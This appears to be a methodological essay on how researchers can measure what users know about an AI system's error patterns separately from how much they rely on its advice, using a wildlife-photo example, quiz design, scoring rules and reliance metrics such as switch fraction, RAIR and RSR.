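# Measuring the gap between what users know about an AI's errors and how they rely on it

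## What the two measures are and why one cannot stand in for the other

In AI-assisted decision making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision. For example, a radiologist reads a scan alongside a classifier's suggestion, or a claims handler reviews a language model's draft verdict. The AI's mistakes are seldom spread evenly across cases. AI systems can fail on tasks that people find easy and succeed on tasks that people find hard. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) use the common name "jagged frontier" for this pattern in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*.

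Some of an AI's weak spots are easy to describe, so a developer can warn users about them, and users can then override the AI there and rely on it elsewhere. To study whether this works, researchers need to measure both what users know about the AI's errors, through quizzes, predictions and written rules, and how much users rely on its advice when they make decisions. A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on the other. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) taught 50 people where a question-answering AI failed. Afterward, 25 of them wrote accurate rules about its failures, but even they often went against their own rules, which stayed on the screen beside each question.

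### Failure region, error knowledge, reliance and trust

Take a translator who works with a machine translation system. The system renders most sentences well and often gets idioms wrong.

Idioms are then a *failure region*, a describable kind of case on which the AI is wrong much more often than elsewhere. The errors must be concentrated because the translator can't learn a pattern from random ones, and the kind of case must be describable because she can't use a pattern that only an engineer can find in the system's internal data.

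*Error knowledge* is what a user correctly believes about where and how often the AI is wrong. It has to be shown by a test, because ticking "I understand this system's weaknesses" on a form is no evidence that the user does. The translator has error knowledge if she can pick the sentence type the system handles badly from a list and say roughly what share of idioms it gets wrong.

*Reliance* is the behaviour of letting an AI's advice determine one's decision. The translator relies on the system when she puts its version of an idiom into her final text. *Over-reliance* means accepting wrong advice, and *under-reliance* means rejecting right advice. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) gives the example of a programmer who accepts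 insecure code from a language model. Accepting the code counts as over-reliance, whatever her opinion of the model.

*Trust* is an attitude toward the AI, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines it as the expectation that an agent will help one achieve one's goals under uncertainty and vulnerability. The translator may rate the system six out of seven for trust and still write every sentence herself because her client forbids machine output. A colleague who rates it two may paste in its output when the deadline is five minutes away. *Trust in automation* mentions operators who trust an automated system but lack the time to engage it, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) mentions people who trust a system little but have to rely on it anyway.

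A single trust score also can't show whether a user trusts the system less in the areas where it tends to fail. Lee and See separate the calibration of trust (how well it matches the system's capability) from its specificity (how far it attaches to particular functions or modes). A translator whose overall trust matches the system's overall accuracy is well calibrated, but she may still trust it equally on idioms and plain sentences, even if it makes more errors on idioms.

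The vocabulary comes from research on automation in settings such as aviation and shipping. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" for overreliance and "disuse" for underreliance, and Lee and See later defined trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. Research on AI has since adopted the distinction. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), on explainable AI, associates questionnaires with trust and behavioural measures with reliance. The review by Raees and Papangelis includes only studies with objective measures of appropriate reliance, 22 in all.

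### Three comparisons

With beliefs, decisions and correct answers all on record, a researcher can make three different comparisons. Each answers its own question.

| Comparison | Question | What the study has to record |
|---|---|---|
| Belief against truth | Is the user informed about the AI's errors? | The user's tested beliefs; the AI's actual record |
| Reliance against belief | Does the user act on what she believes? | Her tested beliefs about the AI and about herself; her decisions |
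| Reliance against outcome | Do her decisions pay? | Her decisions; the correct answers |

One measure compares a user's beliefs about when the AI is right with when it actually is, without considering her decisions. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal et al., 2019) gives a simple formal version, in which the user's mental model of the AI is a function *m* that labels each input *x* true if she trusts the AI to solve it correctly and false if she doesn't. She is misinformed wherever *m* doesn't match the AI's actual successes and failures. A finer version replaces true and false with probabilities, since few real systems fail on every case in a region of inputs.

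Reliance against outcome, by contrast, does not measure beliefs. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which appropriate reliance rose from 61.8% under the plainest interface to 66.9% under the richest. The gain came from participants following correct advice more often, with no detectable change in how often they overrode wrong advice. This is a useful finding about interfaces, but it does not show what the participants believed about the AI's errors. A person who does not know that the AI is weak on a case and a person who knows but accepts the advice anyway produce the same data.

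Those two people differ in how their reliance compares with their beliefs, which is the comparison at issue here. It takes more care than the others, because a user can know that the AI is often wrong in an area and still be right to accept its answer. Ibrahim and colleagues write that a decision to rely depends on how likely the user thinks the AI is to be correct, how likely she thinks she is to be correct herself, and what is at stake either way. If the translator knows that the system gets seven idioms in ten wrong in a language she barely reads, but expects to get nine in ten wrong on her own, it is sensible for her to accept its version.

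Observed reliance therefore has to be compared with *belief-implied reliance*, the reliance that would be best if the user's stated beliefs about the AI and herself were true. The *knowledge-reliance gap* is the difference between observed reliance and belief-implied reliance. A user can show a gap by rejecting everything in the failure region or by accepting everything there.

This comparison requires first checking the user's beliefs against the truth. A second translator might wrongly believe that the system fails on long sentences, so she would rewrite those and let the idioms through. Her decisions would be poor but would match her beliefs exactly, so she would need better information. The translator who knows about the idioms and still lets them through would gain nothing from a second briefing. An experimenter who recorded only decisions could not tell the two translators apart and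 might prescribe the wrong remedy.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research on how people deal with false output from conversational AI. It separates skepticism (recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking) from verification and from reliance. Its table of 18 studies marks all of them as examining reliance but only two as examining skepticism. Researchers who did not measure skepticism have tended to infer it from a drop in reliance, which assumes the connection between the two that is in question.

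Definitions can build in the same assumption. In the formal model of Mozannar and colleagues, the user sees the case *Z* and a message *A* from the AI, and applies a rule *r*(*Z*, *A*). She adopts the AI's answer if *r* = 1 and gives her own if *r* = 0. The model treats this rule as her mental model of the AI. This is convenient for choosing teaching examples, but it equates knowledge with reliance, so the model cannot represent a gap between them. The gap in their experiment showed up only because participants had also written down their rules.

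Inferring beliefs from bids has a similar limit. Anthis and colleagues measured reliance by letting participants bid for the use of an AI tool that would earn them $0.50 if it succeeded. A participant who cares only about expected winnings should bid $0.50 times their estimate of the tool's chance of success, so a bid of $0.25 implies a belief that it succeeds half the time. This inference holds only for people who act on their beliefs. Earlier in the session, the same participants had predicted whether the tool would succeed on a series of tasks, earning $0.10 for each correct prediction. These predictions measure belief independently of the later bids.

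### From being told to overriding

Several steps lie between a warning and a changed decision, and each can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. For the translator, the steps are as follows.

1. *Being told.* Someone informs her that the system often gets idioms wrong, or she finds it out from examples.
2. *Remembering.* The warning is still available to her when she sits down to work.
3. *Recognising.* She notices that the sentence in front of her contains an idiom.
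4. *Expecting an error.* She concludes that the system's version of this particular sentence is probably wrong, however fluent it reads.
5. *Overriding.* She replaces it with a version of her own.

A quiz usually tests the first links in the chain. To answer "Which sentences does the system handle badly?", she must have received the warning and remembered it. Sorting sample sentences into idioms and others also tests whshe can recognize an idiom, though under easier conditions than at work, because she already knows from the quiz what to look for. Predicting whether a particular output is wrong also tests whether she expects an error. Her decision about whether to rely on that output depends on every link.

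Modest losses at each link are enough to separate the two scores. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four links after the warning holds nine times out of ten, given that the one before it held. Then a quiz on the remembered warning yields 90%, while she overrides in only 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%, of the cases that call for it. No single step has gone badly wrong. (Finding out which link failed takes tests aimed at each one separately.)

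Lee and See describe the later part of the chain more generally, using a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Circumstances can therefore keep someone with accurate beliefs from acting on them. Taking over from an automated system takes time and effort, while accepting its answer usually takes neither. People can also use what they know about a system's errors without overriding it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes AI-controlled units in a simulated battle that the researchers had set up to stop attacking under certain conditions, one of which required an enemy in the bottom left quadrant. Participants who understood that condition could lure enemies out of the quadrant and keep the AI switched on, so counting how often they switched it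 off would not have measured what they knew.

Users' decisions are no safer a guide to what they know. The translator may reject a bad rendering because it is plainly absurd, without having any view about how well the AI handles idioms. Blanchard and colleagues call this output-based skepticism, which is triggered by features of the answer itself, and contrast it with category-based skepticism, which draws on knowledge that a type of content is prone to error. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, give an example of the output-based kind. In participants' first conversation with an AI advisor that disagreed with them, before it had any track record, the advisor persuaded them 84% of the time when its claim was true and 57% when it was false. The same experiments also found a difference in ratings without a matching difference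 in reliance. Participants who never learned the correct answers said an always-right advisor was wrong less often than an always-wrong one (3.0 against 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but on the final question the two persuaded them about equally often, 90% and 89% of the time. Jones and colleagues leave open whether the ratings reflect an awareness too weak to affect decisions or the participants' view of their own earlier choices.

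### A running example

In an invented example, a user identifies the animals in 40 wildlife-camera photographs, choosing one of four species for each. She first answers alone, then sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer. In ten of the photographs, branches or grass hide part of the animal, and these ten make up the failure region.

| Photographs | Number | AI right | User right on her own |
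|---|---|---|---|
| Animal in full view | 30 | 27 (90%) | 21 (70%) |
| Animal partly hidden | 10 | 3 (30%) | 7 (70%) |

Before the task, she answers every question correctly on a quiz about the failure region. She names partly hidden animals as the AI's weak spot and gives its success rates inside and outside the region.

Her final decisions can't be judged only by whether she takes the AI's answer when the animal is in full view and keeps her own when it is partly hidden. She will match the AI on some of the hidden animals without any influence from it, because both of them identified the animal correctly. With four species to choose from, she and the AI can also disagree and both be wrong, so rejecting its answer does not make hers correct. And she may be certain of one photograph and guessing at the next, which an average of 70% conceals. Suppose her final answer matches the AI's on six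 of the ten hidden animals. Whether six is too many depends on how often she would have matched it unaided and how good she believes she is at identifying the animals.

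## Testing what users know about an AI's errors

The user in the wildlife-camera example answered every quiz question about the AI's weak spot correctly. How much we can learn from her score depends on what the quiz required her to do. Ticking "partly hidden animals" in a list is easier than naming them unprompted, which is easier than noticing one among 40 photographs. The table lists seven test formats, ordered roughly by how closely they resemble the decision she has to make.

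| Format | Sample item | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rating | "I know when this AI makes mistakes." (1 to 7) | None, because the item has no right answer |
| Recognition quiz | "Where is the AI wrong most often: animals in full view, partly hidden animals, or equally often on both?" | Share of items right, with a correction for guessing |
| Free recall | "In which situations does the AI give wrong answers?" | Whether she names the failure region, and how many wrong situations she names |
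| Written rule | "Write a rule for a colleague about when to distrust the AI." | Blind coders' rating of the rule against the true region |
| Sorting | Twelve new photographs: "Is this a kind that the AI often gets wrong?" | Share of failure-region photographs she marks, minus share of the others she marks |
| Case-by-case prediction | One new photograph: "Will the AI identify this animal correctly?" | Share of predictions right, separately for each region |
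| Probability | "Of 100 photographs with a partly hidden animal, how many does the AI get right?" | Squared distance from the truth |

Researchers have no standard choice among these. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Ma, 2024) surveyed studies of AI systems that explain their outputs and found that researchers with similar goals used different evaluation methods. Two studies that both report on "user understanding" may have measured different things, so it helps to check the wording of the items before comparing their results.

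### Self-rated understanding

Users' ratings of their own knowledge measure confidence, which is a poor guide to what they know. Rozenblit and Keil showed in 2002 that people think they know how a bicycle or a zipper works but become much less confident when asked to explain it in detail. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) found something similar among users of explainable AI. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) reports that users in their study who had seen explanations felt that they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

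This is a particular problem for studies that test explanations or training. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that more explanatory material may make a system feel more trustworthy without improving users' understanding of it. A researcher who relies on self-ratings could then report that a briefing worked when it taught users nothing. Self-ratings are still worth collecting alongside a real test, because comparing the two shows which users are wrong about how much they know.

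### Recognition quizzes and lucky guesses

*Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (Inkpen, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) used both a self-rating and a recognition item. Its 58 participants played Stall Catchers, a citizen-science game in which volunteers watch clips of blood vessels in mouse brains and judge whether the blood is flowing or has stalled. A simulated AI recommended an answer. It was right on 75% of the clips for every player, but the researchers varied the kind of error it made. In each block of 40 clips, the AI got nine stalled vessels and one flowing vessel wrong for one group, nine flowing and one stalled for another, and five of each for a third. Players saw the correct answer after each decision in the first block with the AI, but got no feedback in the second.

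Afterwards, 72% of the players disagreed that they knew what types of errors the AI was making, or were unsure. The recognition item that came next had four possible answers, and nobody chose "makes no mistakes at all". The results for the other three were as follows.

| AI's actual errors | "More on stalled" | "Equal on both" | "More on flowing" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly on stalled vessels | 4 | 11 | 2 |
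| Mostly on flowing vessels | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Equal on both | 3 | 12 | 4 |

In all, 33 of 52 players thought that the errors were equally common on both classes, and their share was between 62% and 65% in every group, whatever the AI's actual bias. The 12 players who gave this answer about the balanced AI were right, but that is little evidence that they knew its errors, since players in the other groups gave the same answer just as often when it was wrong. Someone who has noticed no pattern would naturally answer "equal on both". A few players do seem to have noticed a pattern, since nine of the 12 who worked with a lopsided AI and named a class chose the right one. But that is too few people to support a firm conclusion, and seven players in the balanced group also named a class, although the AI's errors favored neither.

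Inkpen and colleagues could see this because they varied the correct answer between groups. If they had tested only the balanced AI, they would have found that 63% of players answered correctly, and might have concluded that most of them understood its errors. A separate "I don't know" option would also help, because players who had noticed nothing could choose it instead of guessing.

Some people will guess anyway, and a short quiz lets many of them through. Take five true/false items with a pass mark of four. There are 32 possible patterns of right and wrong answers, all equally likely for someone who guesses. One pattern has all five right and five patterns have exactly four right, so a pure guesser passes with probability 6/32, or 19%. Suppose that 60% of users pass. If a share *k* of them know the answers and everyone else guesses, then

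*k* + (1 − *k*) × 6/32 = 0.60,

which gives *k* = 0.51. Only about 51% know the answers, and the other nine points are lucky guesses.

Those guessers can create a false gap between knowledge and reliance. About 15% of the users who passed (nine in 60) know nothing about the failure region. If a researcher measures reliance only among users who passed, these guessers seem to be ignoring something they know when they accept wrong advice in that region. The correction applies to the group, so it can't identify which users guessed. It also assumes that each user knows either everything or nothing, but a user who knows two answers and guesses the other three has an even chance of passing.

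A better quiz would stop most guessers from passing. With four answer options per item instead of two, a guesser passes less than 2% of the time. With ten true/false items and a pass mark of eight, a guesser passes about 5% of the time. The quiz writer should also vary the correct answers. If four of the five statements are true, someone who ticks "true" for every one passes without reading them.

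The test items also have to be about the AI's errors. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) had 48 people write a cover letter with an assistant built on a language model. Half first watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half watched one that also explained how it works. The researchers had planted spelling and grammar mistakes in some of the assistant's suggestions. Participants who saw the longer explanation showed a better understanding of the system, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. The researchers had expected the opposite, and suggest that feeling well informed may have led these participants to trust the suggestions too much. Using scores from a quiz on how the assistant works to predict which group would catch more of its mistakes would have given the wrong answer.

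### Free recall and written rules

In free recall, users have no list of options, so they can't find the right answer by elimination. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, used this format in a naval strategy game. Their 26 participants had two AI advisors, one recommending how many aircraft to use for attack and the other how many to use for defence. After each game, participants named the situations in which they thought each advisor had given incorrect suggestions.

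To score such answers, a researcher needs to know which suggestions were incorrect. That is hard to establish in this game because players made up to seven decisions before they saw the final result, and a sensible attack could still end in a loss if the defence failed. Parakh and Feigh infer that the players had the same difficulty. They base this on how players changed their play after a bad result, which indicated that players struggled to tell which advisor's suggestions to adjust and tended to blame one of the two. Free recall is much easier to score in a task like the wildlife photographs, where each piece of advice is right or wrong on its own.

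Even there, scoring takes some care. A user who lists ten suspicious situations will probably include the right one, so the scorer has to count the wrong ones too. A blank answer is ambiguous, since the user may know about the hidden animals but think them too obvious to mention.

A written rule demands more than a list, because she has to state where the failure region begins and ends. Mozannar and colleagues used this format. Rules come in free text, so people have to score them, and the coders should not know which training a participant received or how she decided. A coder who has seen her accept one wrong answer after another may read a vague rule less generously. Two coders should work separately from criteria that they fixed in advance, and the study should report how often they agree. (The two researchers who coded open answers for Inkpen and colleagues, about how players had used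 the AI, reached 85% inter-rater reliability.)

For the wildlife task, a scorer might give full marks for "animals partly behind something", half marks for "animals behind branches" and none for "difficult photographs". Another method is to apply each rule to all 40 photographs and record which ones it picks out. "Distrust it when there is a lot of grass" might pick out eight of the ten hidden animals but also a dozen in full view. This method requires less judgement, although two rules can pick out the same photographs for different reasons. If every hidden animal happened to be photographed at night, "distrust it at night" would get a perfect score and then fail on the next set of pictures.

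Some users know more than they can write down. In *Understanding Mental Models of AI through Player-AI Interaction*, Villareale and Zhu (2021) point out that mental models are often unconscious, so what people say captures only part of them. Villareale and Zhu observed one session of a party game in which players have to make a smart speaker say a given word without saying it themselves. Players began with ordinary questions and later packed in keywords, as if typing a web search. The change showed what they had come to believe about the speaker, even if they would never have put it into words. This evidence from one session is preliminary, but it is a good reason not to treat a poor written rule as proof of ignorance.

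### Sorting new cases

Sorting lets a user show that she recognises a failure case without having to describe it. Guessing scores 0 on average. Marking every photograph always scores 1 − 1 = 0, because she catches every hidden animal but also marks every animal in full view.

How much the test can reveal depends on which photographs it uses. *Beyond Accuracy* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) uses the term *error boundary* for the line between the inputs an AI gets right and those it gets wrong, and describes two ways a user's idea of this boundary can be wrong. If the AI fails on small circles, a user who distrusts all small shapes has an over-generalised idea, and a user who distrusts only small red circles has an over-fitted one.

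Suppose the twelve test photographs show three animals behind branches, three behind grass, three far away in full view, and three close up in full view, and the AI fails on the six hidden animals. A user who thinks that it fails on "animals behind branches" marks only three of those six and scores 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. A user who thinks that it fails on "anything hard to see" marks all six and the three distant animals, and scores 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Their scores are identical, but the first user will miss real errors and the second will reject good advice. A report should therefore give both rates as well as the difference between them.

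As in a quiz, the user already knows what to look for, and even a perfect score does not show whether she thinks the AI gets 5% or 45% of the hidden animals right.

### Predicting whether the AI will be right

Case-by-case prediction is closer to the decision whether to rely on the AI, because the user has to predict whether it will be right about a particular photograph. Anthis and colleagues used this format. Chromik and colleagues instead asked participants to predict what the AI would answer, which doesn't test whether they can recognize an error. A user can foresee that the AI will say "fox" without knowing that the animal is a jackal.

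Overall scores on this test are misleading when the AI is usually right. In the wildlife task, the AI identifies 30 of the 40 animals, so a user who knows nothing and always predicts "right" scores 75%. A second user, who predicts "right" for every animal in full view and "wrong" for every hidden one, is correct 27 + 7 = 34 times, or 85%. Her knowledge of the failure region raises her overall score by only ten points, but on the ten hidden animals alone she scores 70% and the first user scores 30%. Scores should therefore be reported separately for each region.

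The researcher also has to decide whether to show the user the AI's answer before she predicts whether it is wrong. If the user sees the answer, she can identify the animal herself and predict an error whenever the AI disagrees with her, even if she doesn't know where it tends to err. Players in the study by Inkpen and colleagues seem to have done something similar when deciding whether to accept the AI's recommendations. Few could name the class on which the AI erred more, but they rejected about 68% of its wrong recommendations when its errors fell mostly on flowing vessels and about 48% when they fell mostly on stalled ones. They probably caught more errors on flowing vessels because they were better at judging them. Without the AI, players had judged 75% of the flowing vessels correctly and only 57% of the stalled ones. To test knowledge of the AI rather than skill at the task, the researcher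 should hide its answer until the user has made her prediction.

Bansal and colleagues used people's decisions to accept or reject an AI's advice as the test of what they knew about its errors. Workers in an assembly-line game received advice from an AI called Marvin on whether objects were defective. They earned 4 cents for accepting right advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also press a "compute" button, which gave them the right answer but no money. The workers could not learn to do the task themselves, so the only way to earn more was to learn when Marvin failed. They did better when a simple rule described Marvin's errors, and when the errors followed the rule strictly.

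These findings are useful for identifying which errors people can learn to work around, but the workers' decisions only partly reveal what they knew. A worker who believes that Marvin is right with probability *p* expects to earn 4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) cents by accepting, which is more than zero only if *p* is above 0.8. Her choice therefore shows only whether her belief is above or below 80%. In the hardest version, Marvin erred on 85% of the cases inside the failure region and 15% of those outside it, and the share of workers who chose the best action stayed near 50%. But accepting outside the region was worth just one cent on average, so a cautious worker might have understood the pattern perfectly and still declined to accept. The learning curves may also somewhat overstate how well workers learned, since the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter to remove spam and could also have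 removed honest workers who never learned the pattern.

### Stating the AI's accuracy as a probability

To compare reliance with belief, the researcher needs the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy in each region. A user who predicts "wrong" for every hidden animal might think that the AI gets 5% of them right, or 45%. If she expects to identify only 20% of them herself, she should keep her own answers in the first case and take the AI's in the second. The researcher can ask her how many of 100 such photographs the AI would get right, which avoids the word "probability".

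If the study pays for accuracy, the payment rule has to reward her for stating what she believes. One such rule is the quadratic score, also called the Brier score. She states a probability *p* that the AI is right. The researcher then draws a photograph from the region and records *o* = 1 if the AI was right on it and *o* = 0 if not. Her penalty is (*p* − *o*)², and she might receive a dollar minus the penalty.

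Suppose she believes the AI gets 30% of the hidden animals right. If she says 30%, she expects a penalty of 0.7² = 0.49 with probability 0.3 and 0.3² = 0.09 with probability 0.7, an average of 0.21. The table compares this with two other answers, and with a rule that uses the distance between *p* and *o* instead of its square.

| Her answer | Expected penalty, squared distance | Expected penalty, plain distance |
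|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 30% (her real belief) | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Under the quadratic rule, honesty costs her least. Under the plain rule she does best by claiming that the AI is never right, so a researcher who used it would record a more extreme belief than she holds. The result holds for any belief. If she believes *q* and says *p*, her expected penalty is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*),

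and only the first part depends on what she says. It is zero when *p* = *q*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a *proper scoring rule*.

The second part, *q*(1 − *q*), affects how the researcher should read the scores. The AI gets 30% of the hidden animals right, so even a perfectly informed user has an average penalty of 0.21 on them. A user who answers 75%, the AI's overall accuracy, for hidden animals too has an average penalty of about 0.41. The difference of about 0.20 comes from her mistaken belief and equals the squared distance between 0.75 and 0.30.

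Under a proper scoring rule, people who want to earn as much as possible on average do best by answering honestly. Someone who dislikes risk can make her payment more predictable by moving her answer toward 50%, since an answer of 50% earns the same whatever happens. Few participants will work through the algebra, so the instructions should say plainly that an honest answer pays best. The question also reveals the region being tested, which is a weakness under any payment rule. A user who had never thought about hidden animals will still give a probability for them, and the question might change how she treats them afterwards. Asking for a written rule before asking for probabilities shows whether she had thought of the region herself.

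### Estimating a user's picture of the AI from many answers

When users give many such estimates, a statistical model can combine them to infer each user's view of the AI. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) did this in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* with item response theory, a method from educational and psychological testing. The method is usually used to estimate people's abilities and the difficulty of problems from their scores. Kelly and colleagues instead applied it to participants' guesses about how another person or an AI would score, to estimate the ability each participant attributed to that person or AI.

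Each of 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, they estimated how many questions they and another player had each got right. The other player was either a person or a language model, and the researchers matched the two for accuracy on each topic. Closer estimates of the other player's score earned a larger bonus, up to $2. Two thirds of the workers saw the true scores after each set.

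The model gives the AI a perceived ability *a* and each question set a perceived difficulty *d*, both from one participant's point of view. The chance she gives the AI of answering a question correctly depends on the difference between them and equals 1/(1 + *e*^−(*a* − *d*)). If *a* = 1 and *d* = 0, the chance is 73% and she will estimate about nine right answers out of 12. If she sees the set as harder, with *d* = 1, the chance falls to 50% and her estimate to about six. Fitting the model means working backwards from her estimates to the values of *a* and *d* that best account for them. Consistently high estimates suggest a high perceived ability, while one unusually low estimate suggests that she thought that set was hard for the AI. Only the difference between *a* and *d* affects her estimates, so separating them also requires starting assumptions about their usual range.

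Kelly and colleagues tested whether people see an AI as strong on some topics and weak on others by comparing this model with a version that has a separate perceived ability for each topic. On estimates held back for testing, the version with separate abilities gave the workers' estimates of the AI's scores a typical probability of about 18%, compared with 16% for the version with a single ability and 8% for picking a score at random. So workers did distinguish between topics, though modeling this improved the predictions only modestly.

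Workers did not distinguish enough between an AI's abilities on different topics. They expected an AI that was good at one topic to be good at the others, much more than they expected this of a person, although the real scores of people and AIs varied across topics in much the same way. Without feedback, they also expected the AI to get 3.0 more answers right per set than they did themselves, while they expected another person to get 0.8 more right. Workers who saw a weak AI's scores in the first round lowered their estimates on all four topics, even on maths and video games, where their estimates were already too low. After 16 sets with feedback, their estimates for each topic were still too close to the AI's overall average.

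For the wildlife task, this suggests a user who has the AI's overall accuracy about right but thinks it gets 55% of the hidden animals right instead of 30%. She knows the AI does worse on hidden animals but underestimates how much worse. She would get full marks on both a recognition quiz and a question about overall accuracy. The language models in the experiment date from 2022 or earlier and the task was trivia, so the effect may well differ in size today. The method also needs many answers from each person. With just two regions, a researcher can skip the method's model and compare each user's stated percentages directly with the AI's record.

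## Measuring reliance from users' decisions

The user in the wildlife-camera example knows that the AI does badly on partly hidden animals. To find out whether she acts on this, a researcher has to look at her decisions. How much they reveal depends on when she sees the AI's answer.

### One-stage, two-stage and delegated decisions

| Design | What the user does | What it shows | What it can't show |
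|---|---|---|---|
| One-stage | Sees the photograph and the AI's answer together, then answers once | How often she matches the AI and how often she is right | Whether she would have given the same answer without the AI |
| Two-stage | Answers alone, sees the AI's answer, then gives a final answer | Whether she gives up her own answer when the AI disagrees | Whether the AI affected her where they already agreed |
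| Delegation | Decides, before seeing any answer, whether to leave the photograph to the AI | Which kinds of case she is willing to hand over | Whether she would have caught the AI's error on seeing it |

One-stage decisions are the closest to ordinary work. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that in many real settings nobody makes an independent judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. However, a user's decision may match the recommendation without being influenced by it. A control group that works without the AI shows how often people match it anyway on average, but not whether the AI influenced a particular decision.

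A two-stage decision settles this by recording her first answer. It has become the usual design, used in 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Its drawback is that people may stick to their first answer because they have committed to it.

When a user delegates a case, she can't reject an answer for looking absurd, because she hasn't seen it. Her choice depends on how well she expects the AI and herself to do on this kind of case, and on how much work she wants to save. If handing over a photograph costs nothing, a tired user may delegate the hidden animals too, whatever she knows about them. The bids that Anthis and colleagues collected are a form of delegation with a price, which discourages people from handing over cases just to save effort.

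### The user's 40 decisions

The user in the running example makes two-stage decisions, and the table gives her full record. She matches the AI on eight hidden animals here, instead of the six assumed earlier. A "switch" means that she gives up her first answer for the AI's. Otherwise, she keeps her first answer.

| AI's answer | User's first answer | Partly hidden: photographs | Partly hidden: switches | Full view: photographs | Full view: switches |
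|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | – | 19 | – |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong, another answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong, the AI's answer | 1 | – | 0 | – |
| Total | | 10 | 5 | 30 | 8 |

She and the AI initially disagree on 18 photographs, seven with a hidden animal and 11 with an animal in full view. The other 22, where they already agree, can't show whether she defers to the AI. The main measures are as follows.

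| Measure | Partly hidden | Full view | All 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | 8/10 (80%) | 27/30 (90%) | 35/40 (88%) |
| Switch fraction | 5/7 (71%) | 8/11 (73%) | 13/18 (72%) |
| RAIR | 1/1 (100%) | 6/8 (75%) | 7/9 (78%) |
| RSR | 2/5 (40%) | 1/2 (50%) | 3/7 (43%) |
| Final accuracy | 5/10 (50%) | 26/30 (87%) | 31/40 (78%) |

### Agreement rate and switch fraction

The *agreement rate* is the simplest measure, and the only one in the table besides accuracy that a one-stage study can also compute:

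agreement rate = final answers that match the AI's ÷ all decisions.

Her rate is 80% on hidden animals and 90% on the others. The lower rate on hidden animals doesn't show that she is using what she knows, because her agreement was already lower there before she saw any advice. Her first answers matched the AI's on three of the ten hidden animals (30%) and on 19 of the 30 others (63%). Seeing the AI's answers raised her agreement by 50 points on the hidden animals and by only 27 points on the rest.

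In *Under what influence* (2026), Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues therefore treat the agreement rate as a measure of alignment that can't establish influence. They propose an "influence index", which is a statistic for how well users' final answers match the AI's, minus the same statistic for their first answers. They applied their measures to four medical studies with 330 clinicians and over 15,000 decisions. Agreement with the AI reached 81%, but the highest influence index was 0.27.

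The *switch fraction* leaves out the cases where the user and the AI agreed from the start:

switch fraction = disagreements in which the user changes to the AI's answer ÷ all initial disagreements.

When she disagrees with the AI, she defers to it 71% of the time for hidden animals and 73% of the time for other animals, so the apparent caution disappears.

Researchers don't all use the same denominator. Campagner and colleagues give the definition above when reviewing earlier work, but they also report that the literature uses "switch fraction" for a measure that divides by all recommendations given. By that measure, she scores 5/10, or 50%, for hidden animals and 8/30, or 27%, for the others. This makes her look almost twice as ready to defer where the AI is weak, but only because she disagrees with it more often there. Comparing two studies therefore requires checking what each one divided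 by.

Neither measure accounts for whether the user or the AI was right. A user who switches only when the AI is right can have the same switch fraction as one who switches only when it is wrong.

### Weight of advice

When answers are numbers, people can move part of the way toward the advice. *Weight of advice* measures how far they go:

weight of advice = |final answer − first answer| ÷ |advice − first answer|.

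Suppose the user estimates an animal's weight at 20 kg, the AI says 30 kg, and she settles on 26 kg. Her weight of advice is 6/10, or 0.6. A value of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. The vertical bars remove the sign, so a final answer of 14 kg also gives 0.6. Without the bars, the result would be −0.6, which is more informative because it shows that she moved away from the AI's estimate. If her first answer equals the advice, the denominator is zero and the measure is undefined.

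There is no halfway point between two species names, so weight of advice is 1 for each disagreement where she switches and 0 where she keeps her answer. Her average is therefore the same as the switch fraction, 5/7 on the hidden animals and 8/11 on the others. Weight of advice is worth computing only for numerical answers, and even then it doesn't show whether she moved closer to the truth.

### RAIR and RSR

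Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do take correctness into account. *Relative AI reliance*, or RAIR, covers the cases where the AI could have helped:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the fraction of cases in which the user took the AI's answer, counting only cases where her first answer was wrong and the AI's was right.

*Relative self-reliance*, or RSR, covers the cases where the AI could have done harm:

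RSR is the fraction of cases in which the user kept her first answer, out of all cases where that answer was right and the AI was wrong.

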